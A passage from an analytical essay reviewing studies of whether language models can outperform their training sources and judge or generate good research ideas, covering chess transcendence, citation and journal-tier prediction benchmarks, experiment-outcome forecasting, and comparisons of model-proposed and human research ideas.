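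A low temperature could therefore be bad for choosing research problems. If writers favour a small extension over a new proposal by 70 to 30, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will propose the extension more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever is better.

### Chess players rated 1000

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real games. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data. They first prove that, if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that perfectly copies the frequencies of their answers can't outperform the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low temperature it can, even with data from a single expert, if that expert usually finds the best answer and otherwise picks at random.

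Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The text included the moves and the results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each network by playing it 300 times against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

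At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 should take about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000, by the usual formula for chess ratings. The third network didn't play better than the players it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the weakest network's moves and find out where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the theory, since a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then ruin it with one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Even at the low temperature, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent at a temperature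 of 1.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like an erratic player rated 2000, because they lack some understanding of the game that most others at their level probably lack too. The team found less variety in the stronger group's moves, but could measure this only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of a game. It's also possible that a network of this size can't learn to play much above a 1500 rating from lists of moves.

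They also caution that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

A vote is only one way for a model to outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways and test each with simulated experts who wrote short texts about invented people and places.

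The chess experiment was an example of skill denoising. Another experiment tested it with simulated experts, each of which knew as little as 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it did about as well as a single expert.

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 95 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 72.5 per cent. If the lawyer writes 90 per cent of the texts about law and the cryptographer writes 90 per cent of those about cryptography, a model that copies the frequencies is right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5 per cent of the time, with no change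 in temperature. If both write equally about everything, the advantage disappears. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if, on the whole, the expert who knows more about a question also writes more about it. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects.

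Selection can correct a misconception that most people hold if the few who know better write most of the text about it. This may work well for cryptography. I expect it to work less well for judgements about which research is worth doing, because people who decide that a line of research is a dead end tend to leave it, and the people who keep writing about it are those who still believe in it.

In skill generalisation, the model answers a question that none of its sources could. One expert might know which town a person was born in and another which country that town is in, but no expert knows both. After training on 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts, a model correctly combined facts from different experts 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it could write out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60 per cent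 of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each half.

They say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had, even combined. Candidate seven, the check on last year's result, could come from generalisation if one paper mentions the oddity in the data and another explains what usually causes such oddities. If nobody has recorded either fact, it would take discovery.

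### When the whole field is wrong

These results remove one common objection to using predictive models for appraisal. A model that learns from a field's recorded choices could rank the research group's ten candidate experiments better than a typical member of the field, just by being more consistent or by combining what different people know. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models have beaten panels of experts at some tests of research taste.

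But suppose that everyone in the field is too impressed by large experiments. Candidate seven is truly worth 1 point more than candidate four, which repeats last year's experiment with more data. Every reviewer overrates candidate four by 2 points, so on average they put it 1 point ahead. Their individual comparisons also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a single reviewer prefers candidate seven 37 per cent of the time. The average of 25 reviewers has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the panel prefers candidate seven 5 per cent of the time. A model that averaged the reviewers perfectly would do no better than the panel, and people might easily mistake its consistency for good judgement.

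The reviewers' scores can't reveal the 2-point error, because they would look the same if candidate four really were better. Correcting it requires evidence other than the reviewers' opinions, such as experimental results, which have sometimes overturned what most experts believed. In Goldberg's study, this evidence was the diagnoses, and using them with the same 11 scores produced a much better formula.

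Even the diagnoses were psychiatrists' opinions, though, and they rested on the assumption that it was useful to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual dropped neurosis as a category of illness. Goldberg's formulas could place patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic more consistently than the clinicians could, but nobody would have found a different way to classify patients by adjusting the formulas' weights.

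## Can models pick the better idea?

A model that averages out its sources' mistakes should beat individual experts at choosing between research ideas. Several teams have tested models on this task since 2025. Some fine-tuned models have beaten panels of experts, but on another test the best model did little better than chance. The teams define "better" differently. Some mean the idea that the research community received more warmly, while others mean the one that experienced researchers prefer in advance or the one that worked.

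### Which paper got more citations?

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to tell which of two papers had more citations. They took 2.1 million papers published by the end of 2024 from an online archive, and paired papers from the same narrow field and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and the lower count was at least 30 per cent below the higher. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them from physics.

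The model reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. Tong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. It makes eight attempts at each pair, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that pair more likely. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75, so a right answer is 0.25 above average and a wrong one is 0.75 below. If all eight give the same answer, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

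Language models often favour whichever option comes first. The team therefore showed each test pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. The score is then

$$s = c \times a$$

where $c$ is the share of pairs on which the model sticks to its answer and $a$ is its accuracy on those pairs. A model that tosses a fresh coin each time sticks to its answer half the time and is right on half of those pairs, so it scores 25 per cent. One that always picks the first option scores 0. A model that follows a fixed but useless rule, such as choosing the longer title, can score 50 per cent. One small model scored only 5.3 per cent before training, which must mostly reflect a habit of favouring one position.

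The best trained model scored 69.7 per cent on 1,000 test pairs before training and 82.7 per cent after. It isn't clear how much of this gain was new judgement. A model that keeps its answer on 80 per cent of pairs when the two ideas are swapped, and is right on 87 per cent of those, scores about 70 per cent. If training only made it favour one position less, so that it kept its answer on 95 per cent of pairs with the same accuracy, it would score about 83 per cent.

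GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model with no special training for this task, scored 81.6 per cent. The trained model therefore led by only 11 pairs in 1,000, and a different sample could have reversed that lead. The trained model did better in mathematics and physics, but GPT-5.4 led in computer science by 87.5 to 83.5 per cent. A majority vote of three other general models reached 84.4 per cent, but their test was easier because the team showed them each pair in only one order.

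The better evidence that training taught the model something comes from papers it can't have read. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, its score rose from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. Some of those papers came out before the model that Tong and colleagues started from, so they also looked separately at 194 pairs from the last four months of the year, where the score rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent.

The skill also carried over to other fields, though less strongly. Training on computer science papers alone raised the same starting model's score from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics. Training on all the fields raised the score from 65.0 to 70.6 per cent on 160 pairs of biology preprints, which come from a different archive.

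A model could do well by recognising fashionable topics or work from famous departments. To check this, the team matched 541 pairs by faculty member, field and quarter of publication, and another 245 by similarity of title and abstract. Training still improved the two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs, so fame and broad topic can't explain the whole gain.

Two features of the test make it easier than choosing among proposals. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the model sees the results as well as the idea. The winning paper in each main test pair also had at least twice as many citations as the loser, and at least 32 more, which excludes close calls. Even if citations were a perfect measure of worth, a high score here wouldn't show that the model could have picked the winner before anyone did the work. (Tong and colleagues also used a smaller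 judge to train a model that proposes ideas.)

### Guessing the journal from the pitch

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that citations take years to accumulate, while decisions about research have to be made sooner. They instead used a measure available earlier, the standing of the journal that published the work. Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. A model then had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. With four tiers, random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

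All the test articles appeared after June 2025. For management, Gong and colleagues trained on 4,479 older pitches labelled with their tiers. They applied the ordinary next-token loss only to the tier name, which is a single token. This is a very pure case of a predictor learning appraisal from recorded decisions.

The best fine-tuned model in management, a small one with 4 billion parameters, named the right tier for 59.2 per cent of 120 pitches. The team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who individually averaged 36.2 per cent. Their majority vote was right on 41.6 per cent of the 89 pitches where it produced a clear winner. Eleven leading general models, given instructions based on experts' criteria, averaged 31.1 per cent. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0 per cent (public administration) and 85.5 per cent (psychology).

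Voting gave the human judges only limited help. A panel of 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote still reached only 40.8 per cent. Like Goldberg's clinicians, the judges probably shared some errors, perhaps about the boundaries between tiers. The editors hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged in, but agreed moderately on the order of the pitches. Someone can rank articles sensibly without knowing how good one has to be for a second-tier journal.

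The general models made cruder errors in sorting pitches into tiers. Six of the eleven put no pitches in the bottom tier, although a quarter belonged there. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in one tier. Gong and colleagues blame training on human preferences, which rewards agreeable answers.

They also tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning on the same management data. It reached 40.3 per cent, well below the 55.0 to 59.2 per cent of the four models they fine-tuned directly. They think it did worse because editors' standards are tacit, and putting such judgements into words makes them worse. This explanation fits Polanyi's view of how scientists choose problems. But Tong and colleagues got good results by training their judge to reason in writing on about 160 times as many examples, so too little data could also explain the failure.

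### Proposals that nobody has carried out

Citations and journal publication go to finished work, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on proposals for AI safety experiments that had not been run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to motivating questions, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. A model is correct when it picks the proposal the researchers preferred.

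Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that agreement couldn't come from discussion between them. They agreed 53 per cent of the time before discussion, and 68 per cent of the time on preferences that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

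For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The team selected these pairs because somebody had a strong preference, so researchers would probably agree less often about an ordinary shortlist. Nobody ran the experiments, so the agreement figures don't show whether the preferred proposals were actually better.

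The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would score 50. There were so few pairs that its true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test gives fairly good evidence that the models did worse than the researchers, but almost no evidence about which model is best.

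Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. That would make them worse at choosing from a shortlist of experiments on a single problem, where every candidate is at least roughly on topic.

### Which method will win?

Experiments can test whether a model picks the better idea, because their outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of methods that AI researchers had compared in published papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The model reads descriptions of the methods with the results removed and predicts which one did better on more benchmarks (standard tests).

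They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a program that searches for related papers and summarises them. At least one method in every test pair appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search covered only papers from before that date. The system scored 77 per cent on 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1 with the search program but no fine-tuning scored 51.9 per cent.

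Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of 51.9 per cent as no better than guessing. But they counted a pair as correct only if the model was right in both orders, so a model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25 per cent. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on three quarters of the pairs, it was right on 69 per cent of those. It may have been quite good at identifying which methods work, but easily affected by their order.

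The comparison with people used 45 pairs of ideas from research on language models, which the team describes as a challenging subset. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the system on 29 (64.4 per cent). Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic with hindsight would have given 27, so the system was only slightly better than the best people, and its lead over the majority was only seven pairs.

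It is still striking that five specialists did no better than chance. Individually, they agreed with their own majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 69 per cent for five people guessing at random. The little judgement they shared may have misled them. In pairs where the more mathematically complicated method was the worse one, the mathematics often swayed people but not the system.

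In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark. Their fine-tuned model has only 8 billion parameters and doesn't use a search program. It scored 77.1 per cent on held-out pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 given only instructions. A version of their model that wrote out its reasoning, and was trained partly by reinforcement learning, scored 71.35 per cent.

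The directly fine-tuned model was more accurate when the two methods' scores were further apart. It was right on 71 per cent of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 86 per cent of pairs about two apart. Most of the other tests leave out close calls, so their results may overstate how well models pick the better idea.

### How much the top-ranked idea gains

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the score an idea would produce, which would show how much better one idea is than another, not just which is better. They used eight small machine learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds, each with a working program and a known score. Three models proposed changes to the programs and carried them out. Five models then saw the program, the proposed change and the edited code, and predicted the new score. After removing failed runs, the team had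 269 ideas with measured outcomes.

The team reports $R^2$, the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against the outcomes, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half the variance in the actual changes. Fable 5.1 had 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, GLM-5.3 0.18 and Kimi K3 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether an idea would help or hurt in 82 per cent of cases.

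There is a simple way to turn $R^2$ into the value of a choice. Suppose that the ideas' true effects and the model's predictions both follow a bell curve, and that their correlation is $\rho$. An idea whose prediction is $z$ standard deviations above the average prediction then has, on average, a true effect $\rho z$ standard deviations above the average effect. Among $n$ ideas, the highest prediction is on average some number $m_n$ of standard deviations above the mean, and so is the highest true effect. Therefore

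$$\frac{\text{expected gain from the top-ranked idea}}{\text{expected gain from the best idea}} = \frac{\rho\, m_n}{m_n} = \rho = \sqrt{R^2}$$

where both gains are measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 the ratio is $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70 per cent, and for Kimi K3 it is 36 per cent. With ten ideas $m_n$ is 1.54, so picking at random gains nothing on average, picking Opus 5.5's favourite gains 1.08 standard deviations, and picking the best idea gains 1.54. A model can therefore be quite useful while leaving half the variance unexplained. The 70 per cent is a share of the gain, though, and not the chance that the model's favourite is the best idea.

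The result depends on how much the ideas vary. Half the time, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, which probably widened the spread. Experienced researchers would leave most of those ideas off their shortlist. If the shortlisted ideas varied half as much, and the model's errors stayed the same size, $R^2$ would fall from 0.49 to 0.19 and the model's top-ranked idea would achieve 44 per cent of the best idea's gain instead of 70.

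Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, for instance, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. A sensible forecaster with incomplete information should do the same, because some of any extreme result comes from things nobody could have foreseen. Someone choosing an experiment, however, needs to know how large a change to expect when the model predicts a large one. The reported figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. A group deciding whether the favourite is worth a month of computing should therefore discount the prediction a little.

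Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for the program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for the one that identifies dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. The team ran each idea only once, so luck accounts for part of what the models failed to predict. All eight tasks were much smaller than training a language model.

### Why the scores differ so much

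In the table, "prompted" models had instructions but no special training for the test. Where a model had to give the same answer in both orders, guessing at random each time scores 25 per cent, and following a fixed but useless rule scores 50 per cent. A dash means there is no score to compare.

| What counts as right | Guessing | People | Fine-tuned or specially trained model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
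| The paper with more citations | 25–50% | – | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| The journal's tier (management) | 25% | 41.6% | 59.2% | 31.1% (average of 11) |
| The proposal that researchers preferred | 50% | 77% | – | 60% |
| The method that won on more benchmarks (45 pairs) | 50% for people, 25–50% for models | 48.9% | 64.4% | – |
| The same (all 1,585 pairs) | 25–50% | – | 77% | 51.9% |
| The method with the higher leaderboard score | 25–50% | – | 77.1% | 61.1% |
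| The size of the change in a program's score | $R^2$ = 0 | – | – | $R^2$ = 0.49 |

Scores in the same column aren't comparable because the targets differ. A general model is trained on a lot of text about which topics are popular, which helps it predict citations. It is also trained on text about which journals are prestigious, but that isn't enough for it to recognise a second-tier management article from two paragraphs of theory.

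Fine-tuning may help partly by teaching models the conventions of a test. Gong and colleagues showed models pairs of management pitches and asked which pitch was better. Their fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose the one from the better journal in 84.3 per cent of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. General models could usually pick the better pitch, even though they hardly beat chance at naming a pitch's tier. The advantage from fine-tuning was about 6 to 8 points, far less than the scores on naming tiers would suggest. The editors might also have done much better with pairs, since they agreed more about the order of pitches than about their tiers.

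Newer general models have done better than the ones Wen and colleagues found to be near chance, which date from 2025 or earlier. A year later, GPT-5.4 nearly matched a specially trained judge on citations, and Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the effect for most changes to a program. The strongest models in the program test also improved when they reasoned for longer, with the $R^2$ of Opus 5.5 rising from 0.35 to 0.49, but longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 name journal tiers. Perhaps reasoning helps more when there is a mechanism to think through, such as the effect of a line of code, than when the answer depends on editors' habits.

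Memory can also inflate scores, because a model that has read a famous paper, and hundreds of later ones that cite it, can pick that paper without judging its idea. This could affect the main citation test, whose papers all date from 2024 or earlier, and the leaderboard pairs of Mule and colleagues, who drew their training and test ideas from the same years. When they tried leaderboards outside language research, with results from 2024 onwards, their directly fine-tuned model's score fell from 77.1 to 45.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0. The new pairs differed from the old ones in subject, date and difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to memory.

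A version of the same model that gives reasons scored 67.5 per cent on Wen and colleagues' benchmark pairs without further training, which is better evidence of a transferable skill. Wen and colleagues ran the strictest check on memory, using 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and their own system got 63.6 per cent right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

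Even on new papers, a model may respond to how an idea is written rather than to the idea itself. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to brief statements, one small fine-tuned model's score dropped from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. It had evidently learned a good deal from the theoretical framing and how authors describe their contribution. This weakness isn't inevitable, since the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent.

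Published comparisons contain another cue. A paper's own method usually beats the older methods it reports, so a model could do well just by identifying the newer one. Wen and colleagues split their test by whether the newer method had won, and their system's accuracy barely changed. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it either. They then used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts. The system averaged 81.3 per cent on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5 per cent where it didn't, so it used such cues somewhat but didn't depend on them. One of the models that Mule and colleagues trained was less robust. It sometimes justified its choice by calling a method more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

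The proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues offer few such cues. One model wrote all of them, so they probably differ little in polish or in signs of the author's experience, and all were unpublished. The lack of cues may be one reason models did worst on that test. It also makes the test more like the choice a research group faces, since ten candidate ideas from the same people tend to sound alike.

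### Choosing one experiment out of ten

The bell-curve model also shows roughly what a score on pairs would be worth to the group with ten candidate experiments and computing time for one. If $a$ is the accuracy on pairs drawn at random, the correlation between the model's ranking and the true values is

$$\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

and $\rho$ is again the share of the best experiment's gain that the top-ranked one captures. An accuracy of 60 per cent, like Fable 5's agreement with safety researchers, gives 31 per cent of the gain. Its margin of error, from 50 to 70 per cent, covers everything from none of the gain to 59 per cent of it. The 64.4 per cent that beat the language researchers gives 44 per cent, and the 77 per cent on the full set of benchmark comparisons gives 75 per cent. For the citation judge, 82.7 per cent gives 86 per cent.

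The higher figures probably overstate how well models choose. A model that captures half the best experiment's gain would be right on 67 per cent of random pairs, but on 79 per cent of pairs whose true values are two standard deviations apart. Tests that keep only clear winners therefore make a model look better than it would on a real shortlist. Requiring a model to be right in both orders lowers its score, because any answer that changes with the order counts as a mistake.

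The journal scores instead measure how often a pitch is put in the right tier. Given ten management pitches like those in the test, the fine-tuned model would place about six correctly, the editors' majority about four and a typical general model three. The group would then have to choose among the pitches in the top tier. The fine-tuned model's confidence could help, since it was a better guide to accuracy than the editors' confidence. Across all eight fields, the fine-tuned models were right about 95 per cent of the time on the tenth of answers they were most confident in, which would be only one answer in a group of ten pitches.

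Each kind of gain is also measured by a different standard. The citation judge would pick the experiment likely to attract the most citations, and a model trained on safety researchers' preferences would pick the one they liked best. Neither choice would necessarily tell the group the most about its own problem. For candidate seven, the check on last year's result, the citation judge would also lack the abstract it normally has, because nobody can write one until the check is done. If the result turns out to be wrong, the paper may attract a lot of attention, and if it holds up there may be no paper.

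Predicting outcomes avoids relying on other people's opinions, but comparing ideas this way requires a common score. Wen and colleagues compared methods with the same goal, and Bansal and colleagues compared changes to the same program. Candidate four, which repeats last year's experiment with more data, might improve a measurement, and a model could forecast that improvement. Candidate seven isn't meant to improve anything, though a model could estimate the chance that it uncovers a mistake. The group would still have to decide how much finding a mistake is worth compared with a more precise measurement. Agrawal and colleagues call this part of the decision judgement.

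Models may do better when they can learn as they go. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments one at a time and saw each result. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The evidence is weaker when agents rank experiments that they proposed themselves. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents' first choice out of five was the one that model auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases. Chance would give 20 per cent, but taking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well as using its ranking.

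## What problems do models choose?

When models generate research ideas rather than rank existing ones, they tend to concentrate on a small part of a field, and they seldom propose the projects its researchers go on to publish. Most of this evidence comes from cheap models, however. Stronger models made important discoveries in 2026, but in the documented cases they were mostly solving problems that people had posed.

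### Twenty-seven objects on a table

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how artists frame problems. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), they describe asking 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to draw a still life. Each student chose some objects from a table of 27, arranged them on an empty table and drew them.

Getzels distinguished presented problems, which someone else has stated, from discovered problems, which people have to formulate for themselves. A bowl of fruit that the teacher has set up is a presented problem. These students also had an assignment, but they had to decide what the picture would be. They couldn't do that by ranking the options, because twenty-seven objects allow more than 134 million selections, even before anyone arranges them.

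Before each student started to draw, the researchers recorded how many objects the student handled, how closely the student examined them and how unusual the final selection was. Some students picked up a few objects and began almost at once, while others handled many more, turned them over and tried out their moving parts. When artists and critics judged the drawings, the students who had explored more tended to get higher marks for originality. Exploration was less strongly linked to technical skill, which is some evidence that framing and execution are separate abilities.

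About seven years later, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi looked at the former students' careers. Many had given up art, but those who had explored more before drawing tended to be more successful as artists. The relationship was modest, and with only 31 people, a measured correlation of 0.4 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66. Exploring may not have caused the success, since a student who cared more about art might both spend longer on the objects and stick with a difficult career.

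### Ninety thousand proposals

A model asked to propose research in a field is in much the same position as the students. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They collected between 30,000 and 95,000 papers per area, all published by the end of 2025, and had AI agents search them and write proposals. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

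Each agent had 20 steps to search, take notes and draft one proposal. The team tried four kinds of instruction. Some agents were told only which area to work in. Others also received a topic, a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, or a topic with earlier proposals by other agents. The experiments used six models and produced more than 90,000 proposals.

To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and marked which headings agreed. Agreement on something rare counts for more. If a fraction $p$ of human papers agree with another human paper under some heading, that heading has weight

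$$w = -\log_2 p$$

In code generation, 25 per cent of papers shared a problem with another paper, but only 4 per cent shared an approach, so the problem has a weight of about 2.0 and the approach about 4.6. If the proposals match a paper's problem but nothing else about it, the paper counts as about 15 per cent of a full match.

Human papers don't match one another very often either. Their scores, which Zhong and colleagues call the human level, ranged from 10.5 to 13.9 per cent. The models averaged only 18 per cent of that level, or a score of roughly 2 per cent. They did somewhat better at citing the same earlier work as the human papers, reaching 26 per cent of the human level. No set of proposals reached half the human level on either measure. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only slightly before they levelled off.

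The agents given only the name of their area are the best test of problem framing, because nobody had narrowed down the problem for them. In automated research, the team labelled the tasks in 1,136 human papers and found 200 different tasks. The same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, covered 36. Showing the agents a map of the area raised this only to 39. Most of the variety appeared only when the team assigned topics, which raised the number to 125, or to 192 when agents could also see earlier proposals.

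The proposals also repeated one another. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each proposal had no counterpart in the ones most similar to it. The share was about 86 per cent for human papers, but between 13 and 19 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents that worked separately with no assigned topic.

### Do models know what to study but not how?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is in turning a problem into a concrete approach, not in finding directions. They base this partly on how often human papers matched a proposal under each heading, which they report for two models. Averaged over the four areas and four kinds of instruction, the figures are:

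| Part of the idea | Human papers matched by another human paper | By a Llama 4 Scout proposal | By a DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models and other human papers shared a field's problems much more often than its approaches. An approach is more specific than a problem, so two approaches are less likely to coincide. Relative to the human level, Llama was no worse at approaches than at problems, reaching 31 per cent on approaches and 26 per cent on problems. DeepSeek was worse at approaches, falling from 8 per cent of the human level on problems to 5 per cent on approaches and 1 per cent on plans.

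The models also missed most of the human problems. Even Llama matched only about one in sixteen, while other human papers matched about one in four. These models seem weak at both framing and planning, and at least one of them seems worse at planning.

Two documents can address the same problem with different solutions, as an example from the study shows. Some large models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Fetching an expert from slow memory takes time. A 2026 paper describes retraining the part of the model that picks experts so that it reuses recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B wrote two proposals on the same problem. One was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. The other was to retrain the part that picks experts, much as in the human paper.

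### The weakest model resembled people most

Resemblance to what people published is an odd standard for taste, because a brilliant proposal that nobody worked on in 2026 would have scored close to zero. Human researchers also had advantages over the agents, since they could talk to colleagues, read new work during 2026 and respond to the same events. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this difference in information.

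This standard can miss problems like candidate seven, the research group's check on last year's result. Agents that can read only published papers cannot notice the oddity in the logs that prompted the check, and probably no other group's 2026 paper would match it.

To find out whether unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked, the team asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. Each document got two reviews, on scales from 0 to 100. The human papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. Reviewers rated the proposals nearly as high for presentation (58 compared with 62.5) but much lower for likelihood of success (50 compared with 71).

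Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those with one. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched ideas were weaker rather than overlooked opportunities. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost identical, at 37.9 and 39.2. Also, unlike the proposals, the human papers described work that somebody had already carried out and whose results they thought worth publishing, so many human ideas that failed never reached the reviewers.

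The reviews raise a more serious doubt about matching as a measure of taste, because models with higher matching scores didn't always get better reviews. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. The two models from before 2026 averaged 26 per cent of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones averaged 14 per cent, even though the newer ones may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. Perhaps the older models write vaguer proposals, which match more papers.

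All six models were also small or cheap compared with the strongest available at the time. Four were budget or compact versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The largest, K2 Horizon, has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. Strong general models from 2026 ranked ideas far better than those from a year or two earlier, so these results may be a poor guide to the best models. Even among the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored close to the human papers overall, at 46.9, and higher than them on contribution, at 63.5 against 54. That comparison is based on 16 proposals.

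### Ideas that looked better on paper

It is fairer to compare models' proposals with human ones before anyone has done the work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, on one of seven topics, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed both sets of ideas without knowing who or what had written them. On a ten-point scale for novelty, they rated the model's ideas at about 5.6 and the human ideas at about 4.8.

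The people may not have submitted their best ideas. Most came up with one specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it near the middle of their own past ideas. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that models can't come up with anything new.

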